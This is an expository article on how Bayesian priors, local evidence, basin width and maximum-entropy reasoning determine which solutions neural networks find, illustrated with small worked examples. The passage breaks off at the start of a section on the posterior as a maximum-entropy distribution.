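# How priors and maximum entropy shape which solutions a neural network finds

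## Why a training set leaves many solutions open

A neural network is a mathematical function whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs match a training set of examples, each an input $x$ paired with a correct output $y$. The training loss is the average mismatch over these examples. Generalization is how well the network does on inputs outside the training set, which is usually what its users care about.

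A learning algorithm can compute the training loss but not the error on unseen cases. Many functions also fit any finite set of examples perfectly but differ elsewhere. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that learning therefore also requires choosing which functions to consider and how to break ties among those that fit equally well. For a neural network, the architecture fixes the available functions, and the training procedure breaks the ties.

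### A network with six weights

Take a network with one input and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x + b_1) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x + b_2).$$

Suppose the training set is the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). In setting A, $a_1 = w_1 = 1$ and the other four weights are zero, so the network computes $f(x) = x$ for positive $x$. Setting B keeps the same first unit and adds $a_2 = -2$, $w_2 = 1$, $b_2 = -2$. Its output matches setting A's up to $x = 2$ and then decreases. At $x = 3$, setting A gives 3 and setting B gives 1, but both have zero training loss, so the three examples are no basis for preferring either.

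A and B are interpolating solutions, meaning weight settings that fit every training example. Both exist because the network is overparameterized, which means it has more weights than it needs to fit the data. Even a single function corresponds to many weight settings. For example, doubling $w_1$ and halving $a_1$ in setting A leaves the output unchanged. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) shows more generally that a network of this type with $k + 1$ hidden units can produce any continuous curve made of $k$ straight pieces, in infinitely many ways.

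The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. It is not convex, because in a convex landscape the straight line between two zero-loss settings would have zero loss throughout. Swapping the two hidden units in setting A leaves the function, and therefore the loss, unchanged. But halfway between the two settings, $a_1$, $w_1$, $a_2$ and $w_2$ all equal one half, the network computes $x/2$, and the mean squared error is about 0.42. The landscape has many minima, which are points where no small change of the weights lowers the loss. Gradient descent searches the landscape by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, estimates that direction from small random batches of examples.

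Larger networks can also fit the same data in very different ways. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) fitted networks of various depths to five noisy points from a cubic curve. Ordinary training produced smooth curves, even for a 12-layer network with about 18,000 parameters, but they also deliberately constructed a wildly oscillating fit with the same kind of network. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), networks were trained with SGD on random labels and then on the true ones. They reached minima that fit the true labels but generalized badly. From the same starting point, a penalty on large weights combined with data augmentation (extra training examples made by altering existing ones) led SGD to good minima instead.

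Sometimes the solutions that fit a training set follow clearly different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking for proper nesting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings such as ")(", where the two rules disagree, the models split into clusters. Models with one layer never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting. The rule that a preference for small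 weights favours therefore depends on the architecture.

### From loss to probability

Bayesian inference describes the tie-breaking with three quantities. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights, fixed before the data are seen. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed outputs $D$, given their inputs. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood:

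$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,p(D \mid w)}{p(D)}.$$

The usual training losses already have this form. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. For a numerical target, suppose that $y$ equals the network's output $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Then minus the log-probability of $y$ is a scaled squared error, $(y - f(x))^2 / 2s^2$, plus a constant. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) gives both correspondences. The noise variance is also an assumption. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) treats squared error as the special case in which the variance is 1 everywhere, and describes networks that learn the variance along with the prediction.

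Now write $L_n(w)$ for the mean over $n$ independent examples of these negative log-probabilities. Probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add, and the likelihood is $\exp(-nL_n(w))$. Hence

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\,\exp(-n L_n(w)).$$

With 1,000 examples, a difference of 0.01 in mean loss changes the relative weight of two settings by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. When two settings have equal losses, as A and B do, the exponential cancels and their posterior ratio equals their prior ratio.

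A common choice of prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Taking minus the logarithm of the posterior, dividing by $n$ and dropping constants leaves

$$L_n(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2},$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is the training loss with an L2 penalty. Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, derive it for cross-entropy, and credit the Bayesian formulation to David MacKay's work of the early 1990s. MacKay himself was modest about this step. After setting it out, MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, remarks that it "adds little new at this stage"; for him the gains came from using the same probability calculus to set $\sigma$ and to compare models.

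In the small example, the choice of $\sigma$ determines how strongly the prior favors setting A over setting B. The squared weights sum to 2 in A and to 11 in B. With $\sigma = 1$, the prior density at A is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times that at B. With $\sigma = 10$, it is only 1.05 times as high, so the prior barely favors A. (These are densities at single points; the probability of a whole region also depends on its size.) By the formula for $\lambda$, 50,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.0005$ imply a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding data while holding $\lambda$ fixed narrows this implied prior.

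Weight decay shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every training step. For plain SGD, this is the same as adding the L2 penalty, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Cautious Weight Decay*. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence fails for SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. For AdamW, a widely used optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, the analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that weight decay acts more like a hard limit, keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, although they lack a proof of convergence. In Bayesian terms, that would be a flat prior over a box. The claim that weight decay is a Gaussian prior is therefore about the L2 penalty, and it applies to a training run only if the optimizer makes weight decay equivalent to that penalty.

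### Three meanings of "prior"

In work on neural networks, "prior" can mean the distribution of the initial weights, the penalty in the loss, or a belief about the weights held before seeing data. A model with two weights shows how the initialization and the penalty can have different effects even when both are based on the same Gaussian.

A model outputs $w_1 + w_2$, and its only training example requires the output to equal 1. Both weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian and trained by gradient descent. Their gradients are identical, so they move by equal amounts until their sum is 1, and their difference keeps its initial value. Bayesian conditioning on the exact sum also leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged. The initial distribution therefore acts as the prior, and each run ends at an exact random sample from the posterior. Adding a small L2 penalty shrinks the difference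 to zero, so every run ends near (½, ½), the peak of the posterior, whatever the initial weights.

In linear models with noisy data, training with a penalty can still produce a sample if we add random noise to the targets and penalize distance from the initial draw instead of from zero. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses a loss of this kind under the name "sample-then-optimise".

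Neural networks are not linear in their weights, and training them usually doesn't produce a posterior sample. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) reviews the case of squared error and infinitely wide layers. Training only the final layer gives a posterior sample, as in the two-weight model, but training all layers, which is the normal practice, does not. At initialization, the random function's outputs at different inputs are correlated in one pattern, but training spreads corrections between inputs in a different pattern because the earlier layers also contribute. The two patterns would have to be proportional for the result to be a posterior sample. The paper's method makes them match by adding to each network a fixed random function that supplies the missing variance.

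Some authors choose to use the same distribution for initialization and the prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the initialization distribution as the Bayesian prior, and *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) requires a default prior to be usable for initialization too, with mean zero and a variance of one over the number of incoming connections. But that scaling is meant to stop the variance from exploding in wide networks, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains, and it gives little information about where good weights lie. In two small digit classifiers, Baldock and Marzari found that training had moved some weights to about 30 times the edge of the initial range in one network and about 890 times in the other. They therefore chose priors 50 and 1,000 times wider than the initialization, since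 a prior confined to the initial range would have excluded the solutions that training found.

Belief is the most demanding of the three meanings and the one least often met in practice. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) describe independent Gauss

 priors of equal variance as the de facto standard for Bayesian neural networks, and say it is unclear whether these priors reflect anyone's true beliefs about the weights.

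### Basins and regions of attraction

A basin is a connected region of weight space around a minimum where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. Its region of attraction is the set of starting weights from which a training algorithm ends in that basin. This region depends on the algorithm as well as the loss and the threshold, and most of it may lie at high loss. With SGD, it has a sharp boundary only if the order of batches is fixed.

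A region of low loss can differ greatly in size from the set of starting points that lead gradient descent to it. Imagine a single weight between 0 and 10. The loss is below the threshold from 1 to 3, rises to a peak at 4, and then falls steadily, dropping below the threshold again at 9.9. Gradient descent from a uniformly random start ends in the narrow region near 10 60% of the time, because every start above 4 leads there. Drawing uniform random values until one has a loss below the threshold gives a weight in that region only about 5% of the time.

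This second procedure is guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that it amounts to a single draw from the prior conditioned on fitting the data. Its outcome depends on prior mass, the probability that the prior assigns to a region, while the outcome of gradient training depends on the probability that the initial weights fall in the right region of attraction.

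Researchers often conflate the size of a basin with the size of its region of attraction. Wu and colleagues conjectured that the regions of attraction of good minima fill nearly all of weight space, so random starts almost surely lead to good solutions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) measured basins with a loss cutoff, found those around good minima larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, and concluded that a random search would more likely land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum. That conclusion assumes that large basins also have large regions of attraction.

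A single basin can also contain both good and bad solutions, as it does with settings A and B. One path from A to B first moves $w_2$ and $b_2$ to their values in B while $a_2$ is still zero, then lowers $a_2$ to $-2$. The second unit outputs zero at all three training points, so the loss stays at zero along the path, while the prediction at $x = 3$ drops from 3 to 1. It is therefore safer to state the question in terms of weights than of basins.

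The volume hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well have far more prior mass than those that do not. Whether it holds for a given architecture, prior and data set has to be tested by experiment, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) notes that experiments so far have given conflicting results. Even where the hypothesis holds, it directly explains only why guess and check succeeds. To explain why SGD succeeds, one must also show that gradient training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their prior mass.

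## How the posterior divides its probability among basins

Among weights that fit the data, guess and check selects regions by prior mass alone, whereas posterior sampling also counts each weight setting in proportion to its likelihood. For a basin $U$, the quantity that matters is therefore the integral of prior times likelihood over the basin,

$$Z_U = \int_U p(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw,$$

which is the basin's local evidence. Dividing it by the same integral over all of weight space gives the basin's posterior probability, so the odds between two basins are the ratio of their local evidences.

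Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the evidence for a whole network as a sum of local evidences, one for each minimum. They also consider Langevin dynamics, which adds isotropic random noise to every step of gradient descent. With the right amount of noise, small steps and enough time, Langevin dynamics samples weights in proportion to their posterior density, so the probability of finding the weights near a given minimum is proportional to that minimum's local evidence. Smith and Le use this to explain why a single posterior sample often has a lower test error than the lowest point of the penalized loss. This proportionality does not automatically hold for SGD, because the noise from small batches is stronger in some directions than in others and varies across weight space.

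Smith and Le integrate over the whole region from which gradient descent leads to a minimum, whereas a basin ends at a loss threshold. The difference is usually small, because the exponential makes high-loss weights contribute almost nothing to the integral. But the threshold must not be too low. In a quadratic basin with $d$ weights, a typical posterior sample has a mean loss about $d/2n$ above the minimum, so a threshold below that level would leave out most of the basin's probability.

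### Fit, prior density and width

The integral rarely has an exact formula, so the standard approach is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near a minimum $w_0$ with a quadratic. In one dimension, let $h$ be the second derivative of the loss there:

$$L_n(w) \approx L_n(w_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w - w_0)^2.$$

The likelihood is then a bell curve with standard deviation $s = 1/\sqrt{nh}$. If the prior hardly changes over that distance, it comes out of the integral as a constant, and the area under the bell curve supplies the rest:

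$$Z \approx e^{-nL_n(w_0)} \times p(w_0) \times \sqrt{2\pi}\,s.$$

The three factors are the fit at the minimum, the prior density there, and the width of the basin. With $d$ weights, the second derivatives form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. Its eigenvalues $h_1, \dots, h_d$ are the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions, and each direction contributes its own width:

$$Z \approx e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\; p(w_0) \prod_{j=1}^{d} \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n h_j}}.$$

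MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), calls everything after the fit term the Occam factor. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform over a range of 10 and the data confine the weight to a range of 0.1. The prior density is 1/10, so the Occam factor is 0.1/10, or 1/100. MacKay interprets this as a model made up of 100 equivalent submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. The negative logarithm of the factor measures the information gained about the weight, here about 6.6 bits. Solutions that require finely tuned weights have small Occam factors, which links the factor to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. MacKay used the factor to compare whole models, such as networks of different sizes, but the same formula compares basins within one network.

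With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\sigma$, the prior adds its own curvature of $1/\sigma^2$ in every direction. Smith and Le's version of the formula includes it:

$$\ln Z \approx -C(w_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \ln(\sigma^2 k_j), \qquad C(w) = nL_n(w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $w_0$ is a minimum of the penalized loss $C$, and $k_j$ are the curvatures of $C$. If the data give no information about a direction, its curvature is $k_j = 1/\sigma^2$ and it has no effect on the basin's unnormalized log probability. A direction in which the posterior is a hundredth as wide as the prior lowers that log probability by $\ln 100$.

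Two early experiments suggest that the evidence can track generalization if the prior suits the problem. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on the same interpolation problem. The log evidence correlated closely with test error, but the correlation was much poorer when MacKay forced all the weights to decay at the same rate. Smith and Le fitted a logistic regression with 785 parameters to 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels, the evidence was always higher for a model that guesses at random than for the regression. With true labels, it was higher for the regression at suitable prior widths, and it peaked at the width that gave the lowest test loss. Logistic regression has only one minimum, so this experiment tested the choice of prior but did not compare basins.

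### Two basins that fit equally well

Suppose a network has a single weight and two basins with the same loss at their minima. Basin A lies at $w = 1$ and has a width of 0.01. Basin B lies at $w = 3$ and has a width of 0.1. (They have no connection with the weight settings A and B of the six-weight network.) The prior is a Gaussian centered on zero with standard deviation $t$. The fit terms cancel, which leaves

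$$\frac{Z_B}{Z_A} = \frac{0.1}{0.01} \times \frac{e^{-9/2t^2}}{e^{-1/2t^2}} = 10\,e^{-4/t^2}.$$

Basin B is 10 times as wide, but basin A has a higher prior density by a factor of $e^{4/t^2}$. The balance between them depends on $t$:

| Prior standard deviation $t$ | Share of A | Share of B | Density at A ÷ density at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 55 |
| 1.32 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | 2.7 |
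| 10 | 9% | 91% | 1.04 |

The data are the same in every row. Treating the prior as constant within each basin changes these figures by a few percent at most.

Minimizing the penalized loss instead selects the single point of highest posterior density. When the basins fit the data equally well, that point is the one nearest zero, so it lies in basin A for every value of $t$, even at $t = 2$, where B holds 79% of the probability.

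The point of highest density also depends on which coordinates we use for the weights. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) explains that a probability density gains an extra factor under a change of coordinates, because stretching an axis spreads the same probability over a greater length. Suppose we describe the weight by $u = \ln w$. The density per unit of $u$ is $w$ times the density per unit of $w$, so B's density triples relative to A's. At $t = 2$ this puts B ahead by a factor of 1.1, and the highest point moves from A to B. The probabilities of the basins stay the same, because B's width in the new coordinate is 0.1/3, and the division by three cancels the tripled density.

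MacKay advised trying several priors and comparing their evidence. In this example, the sum of the two local evidences is greatest near $t = 2.8$, where B holds 86% of the posterior. But the sum there is only about three times its value at $t = 1$, so the data only weakly support the priors under which B holds most of the posterior.

### Widths multiply across directions

A basin's volume scales with the product of its widths along each weight, and real networks have many weights. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ weights occupies $2^N$ times the volume. For 100 directions, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Even a 1% difference in width, repeated over 10,000 directions, gives a factor of about $10^{43}$. Advocates of the volume hypothesis therefore expect differences in volume to outweigh most other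 influences on which solution a network finds.

But prior densities also multiply across weights. Under independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation $t$, a basin with a $2^{100}$ advantage in volume loses that advantage if the squares of its 100 weights exceed the other basin's by an average of $1.39t^2$. This difference is large, since the square of a weight drawn from the prior averages $t^2$, but it isn't extreme. With many weights, one basin therefore gets far more posterior probability than the other, but the prior can still determine which one.

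### How the balance changes with more data

For two basins with minima $w_1$ and $w_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$, the quadratic estimate of the log odds is

$$\ln\frac{Z_1}{Z_2} \approx -n\,[L_n(w_1) - L_n(w_2)] + \ln\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det H_2}{\det H_1}.$$

Only the fit term has a factor of $n$. Every width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but this happens equally in both basins and cancels.

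Suppose the first basin has a mean loss 0.001 lower than the second, but the second has an Occam factor 1,024 times as large. With 1,000 examples, the fit term favors the first basin by only a factor of $e$, so the second is about 380 times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 6,900 examples. With 20,000, the first is almost half a million times as probable, which is the usual sense in which enough data overwhelm a prior.

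If the two basins fit equally well, the fit term is zero for any $n$, and the odds depend only on prior density and width. This holds exactly for classifiers under the likelihood used in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021), which is 1 if a function labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The posterior probability of a function that fits is then its prior mass divided by the total prior mass of all functions that fit. A new example removes the functions that get it wrong but does not change the odds among the rest.

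With a fixed L2 coefficient, however, the prior narrows as $n$ grows, because $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma^2)$. In the two-basin example, quadrupling the data at constant $\lambda$ reduces $t$ from 2 to 1. Both widths halve, so B is still 10 times as wide as A, but most of the posterior probability moves from B to A, even if both basins fit every new example equally well.

New data usually change the shapes of basins too. Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of two image data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured the volumes of the resulting minima on the loss landscape of a small training set. The minima from training on that small set had the largest volumes, although networks trained on more data generalized far better. Adding data shrank nearly all the minima, but it shrank the poorly generalizing ones faster, so the largest basin generalized well only when there were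 enough data. In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, the minimum that training reached was sometimes smaller than minima from larger data sets.

The factors of $1/\sqrt{n}$ cancel only if the data constrain the same number of directions in both basins. MacKay estimates that each constrained direction lowers the log evidence by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$. A basin with ten fewer constrained directions would therefore become about $10^5$ times more probable relative to the other with every tenfold increase in data, so minima with flat directions need separate treatment.

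### The same function can look sharp or flat

Although width matters in these formulas, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that low curvature at a trained ReLU network's minimum is not a reliable sign of good generalization. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$, like the doubling and halving in the six-weight network, changes the curvature but not the function.

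Minima that compute the same function can differ in sharpness, even in a network with one hidden unit. Let the network be $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, with a single training example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(aw - 1)^2$ for positive $w$. Every positive pair with $aw = 1$ fits the example perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. They form a curved valley, and the curvature across it is $a^2 + w^2$. The curvature is 2 at $w = 1$, $a = 1$ and about 100 at $w = 10$, $a = 0.1$, so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

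Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there is another that computes the same function and whose largest curvature is as high as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can make many curvatures large at once. So for any flat minimum that generalizes well, there is a sharp one that generalizes equally well. They also show that in a network with one hidden layer, the connected region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima are equally flat when measured by volume. They argue more broadly that a smooth change of coordinates can also make a flat minimum sharp or a sharp one flat, so flatness means little until one has specified and justified the coordinates.

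Prior mass is not open to these objections. In the one-unit example, give $w$ and $a$ independent standard Gaussian priors. The region where $w$ is positive and $aw$ lies between 0.95 and 1.05 has infinite area, but its prior probability is only about 0.7%. The flat-looking and sharp-looking points both belong to this region, so moving from one to the other cannot change the total. For any function $f$ of a classifier, the corresponding quantity is

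$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[\,w \text{ computes } f\,]\;p(w)\,dw,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for weights that compute $f$ and 0 for all others. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by one factor and the volume element by its inverse, as with the logarithm in the two-basin example, so the integral keeps its value.

Prior mass is unchanged by a change of coordinates only if the prior is converted along with the weights. Placing a new standard Gaussian on the new coordinates produces a different prior, and the mass generally changes. MacKay would count the result as a different model. The invariance of prior mass therefore doesn't determine the coordinates in which a prior should be spread out, and anyone constructing a maximum-entropy prior has to choose them explicitly.

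Zhang and colleagues tested the contrast in a small network trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After the network reached zero training error, they rescaled its layers with $\alpha = 5.9$. The sharpness jumped, while the prior mass of the function was at first unchanged. The steep gradients at the new point then briefly moved the network away from its solution, before further training returned it to nearly the same function and a low sharpness. Before the rescaling, sharpness had also fallen while the function stayed the same, because continued training kept lowering the cross-entropy loss.

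They also produced solutions of varying quality by adding wrongly labeled examples to the training set. The logarithm of prior mass predicted test accuracy well for SGD and two of its variants. Flatness correlated less closely with test accuracy, and the correlation broke down for some combinations of optimizer and data. They estimated prior mass for these finite networks using an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

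Smith and Le reply to Dinh and colleagues that the Occam factor depends on each curvature relative to the prior's. Rescaling the weights without rescaling the prior would change the model, and if one rescales both, the two effects cancel. This answers the objection about changing coordinates. But under a fixed prior, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ still differ in width and in prior density, and one cannot determine the mass of the valley containing both from either point alone.

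Others have tried to fix the definition of flatness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) obtains a sharpness that does not depend on the coordinates by measuring distances between weight settings with the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how much the network's predictions change. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix is not necessary, because any rule for measuring distance gives an invariant curvature if one converts the rule correctly along with the weights. Their analysis does not settle which rule to use, and it covers changes of coordinates but not symmetries within one set of coordinates, such as the rescaling of layers. According to Zhang and colleagues, sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling whole layers can still change when one rescales individual units.

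### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

The Laplace approximation is also inaccurate for the one-unit network. The loss has no curvature along the network's valley, so the estimate based on $H$ alone is infinite. Including the prior's curvature makes it finite but still too high. Suppose there are $n$ copies of the training example, with unit noise variance and standard Gaussian priors. For large $n$, the quadratic estimate around $(1, 1)$ is about 9.5% higher than the true local evidence. More data do not remove the error, because they narrow the valley without straightening it. The error matters little for a single unit, but over 100 independent pairs of weights of the same kind, the errors multiply to a factor of about 9,000.

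MacKay expected the approximation to improve as data accumulate, and a classical theorem supports this. But the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of examples, as *Laplace Approximation in High-dimensional Bayesian Regression* (2015) points out. That paper extends the guarantee to regressions with more variables than examples, provided each model uses only a small subset of the variables. An overparameterized network, which adjusts all its weights at once, meets neither condition. With cross-entropy, there may also be no minimum to expand around. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer keeps lowering the loss, and only the prior stops the weights from growing.

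A single quadratic peak also misses the other minima. Some of these are copies of the same solution that differ only in the order of the hidden units. A network with 10 hidden units in one layer has up to 3,628,800 copies of each solution. MacKay multiplies the estimate by the number of copies, and this factor cancels when comparing two solutions with equally many. Minima that compute different functions are harder to account for. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that one peak poorly represents the true Occam factor of a modern network, and that the approximation heavily penalizes networks with many weights even when they compute simple functions. The paper gives examples of large Bayesian neural networks in which the Laplace estimate and generalization disagree.

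Smith and Le acknowledge that the estimate can also depend on the coordinates, even though the exact evidence does not. Kristiadi and colleagues computed it for one trained network in ordinary coordinates and again after weight normalization, which describes weights by a length and a direction. The fit was identical, but the estimated log evidence fell from −212.7 to −227.1, a factor of more than a million in the evidence itself. The discrepancy arose because the calculation counted redundant parameters and did not convert the Hessian properly, and it disappears with the correct conversion.

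*The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) raises a more general doubt by counting MacKay's division of the evidence into a fit term and a complexity penalty among several conjectural steps in the case for using evidence to choose a single predictive model. The paper finds MacKay's picture of how the evidence can favor simpler models more compelling than the derivation of the two terms, which uses the Laplace approximation. Local evidence is defined as an integral, without that approximation, so a basin's share of the posterior remains well defined even where the formula for the basin's width fails.

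## What a maximum-entropy prior assumes

In the two-basin example, basin A had 85% of the posterior under a narrow prior and 9% under a wide one, given the same data. The weights offer little guidance in choosing a prior because, as Lee notes in *Priors for Neural Networks*, most of them have no interpretable meaning. Lee cites two networks with three hidden units that compute very similar curves from completely different weights.

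The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a prior. One writes the assumptions as constraints and takes the most spread-out distribution that satisfies them.

### Jaynes's principle

The physicist Edwin Jaynes developed the maximum-entropy rule from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) restricts the rule to "testable" information, which means that for any proposed distribution, it must be clear whether the distribution agrees with the information. For example, "the mean of $w^2$ is 1" is testable, but "good networks are simple" isn't testable until someone defines simplicity and says how probable each level of it is.

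For a list of possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. Jaynes also gives a counting argument for maximizing it. If an experiment is repeated $M$ times, the number of sequences of results that produce a given set of frequencies grows roughly as $e^{MH}$, where $H$ is the entropy of those frequencies. If two sets of frequencies differ in entropy by 0.01, then after 10,000 repetitions the one with higher entropy can arise in about $e^{100}$ times as many ways.

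Jaynes notes that the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely only if the constraints include everything that restricts the experiment. Around 1900, predictions of heat capacities based on this kind of reasoning failed because classical mechanics lacked a constraint, later identified as the discreteness of energy levels. Jaynes considers such failures useful because they reveal that an assumption is missing. But a prior on weights usually doesn't describe a repeated experiment, so the case for it rests mainly on assuming as little as possible.

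### Deriving the usual priors on weights

For a continuous weight, take the entropy to be $-\int p(w)\ln p(w)\,dw$ for now. Suppose the only assumption is that some function $f(w)$ has mean $F$. Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, by adding each constraint to the entropy with an unknown coefficient:

$$-\int p\ln p\,dw + \lambda_0\Big(\int p\,dw - 1\Big) + \lambda\Big(\int p f\,dw - F\Big).$$

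At the maximum, a small change of $p$ at any point $w$ leaves this expression unchanged, so

$$-\ln p(w) - 1 + \lambda_0 + \lambda f(w) = 0, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{\lambda f(w)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1, and the constraint determines $\lambda$. If we assume only that $w$ lies between two bounds, there is no $f$ and the density is constant between them. If $f(w) = w^2$, the density is a Gaussian, and $\lambda$ must be negative for the total probability to be finite. If $f(w) = |w|$, the density is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

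| Assumption | Maximum-entropy prior | Penalty added to $nL_n(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ lies between $a$ and $b$ | uniform, $\frac{1}{b-a}$ | none inside the bounds |
| the mean of $w^2$ is $\sigma^2$ | Gaussian, $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$ | $w^2/2\sigma^2$ |
| the mean of $\lvert w\rvert$ is $b$ | Laplace, $\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-\lvert w\rvert/b}$ | $\lvert w\rvert/b$ |

If the only constraint on a network's $d$ weights is that their squared length $\lVert w\rVert^2$ has mean $d\sigma^2$, the maximum-entropy distribution is proportional to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. This is a product of independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the standard prior for Bayesian neural networks. The weights are independent, although the constraint doesn't require it, because any correlation would lower the entropy. Jaynes would count such a correlation as an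 additional assumption.

The main attraction of maximum entropy is that each constraint is a modelling assumption that others can see, dispute and replace. Jaynes describes the maximization as a way to keep out "hidden arbitrary assumptions". But for network weights, the modeller more often chooses the constraint than knows it to be true. This choice matters even when two priors have the same typical weight size. A Gaussian and a Laplace prior can both have a mean absolute value of 1, yet the Laplace prior gives about 100 times as much probability to weights beyond ±5.

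A weak constraint can also have strong consequences when there are many weights. With a million weights and $\sigma = 1$, the constraint fixes only the average squared length, so a prior could satisfy it by putting half its probability on lengths near zero and half on lengths near 1,414. The maximum-entropy prior instead puts more than 99% of its probability on lengths between 998 and 1,002. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues for this reason that the standard Gaussian is not uninformative, because it forces the posterior onto a thin spherical shell that rarely reflects useful knowledge. Jaynes attributes the method's success in statistical mechanics to this kind of sharpness, since it produces definite predictions that experiments can check. For weights, it makes the prior nearly certain about their length, on which the modeller may have no view.

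Giving $\sigma$ its own distribution, instead of fixing it, widens the shell. The weights are then no longer independent, because a large weight makes a large $\sigma$ more likely, and therefore other large weights too. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, shows that such a prior still has a maximum-entropy property, under a different constraint. In the Gaussian case, the averaged prior depends on the weights only through the length of the weight vector, so it is the maximum-entropy distribution with that distribution of lengths. The modeller therefore has to assume a whole distribution of lengths instead of a single average.

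### The posterior is also a maximum-entropy distribution

The same calculation leads from the prior to the posterior. The relative entropy of a distribution $q$ to the prior $p$ is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw.$$

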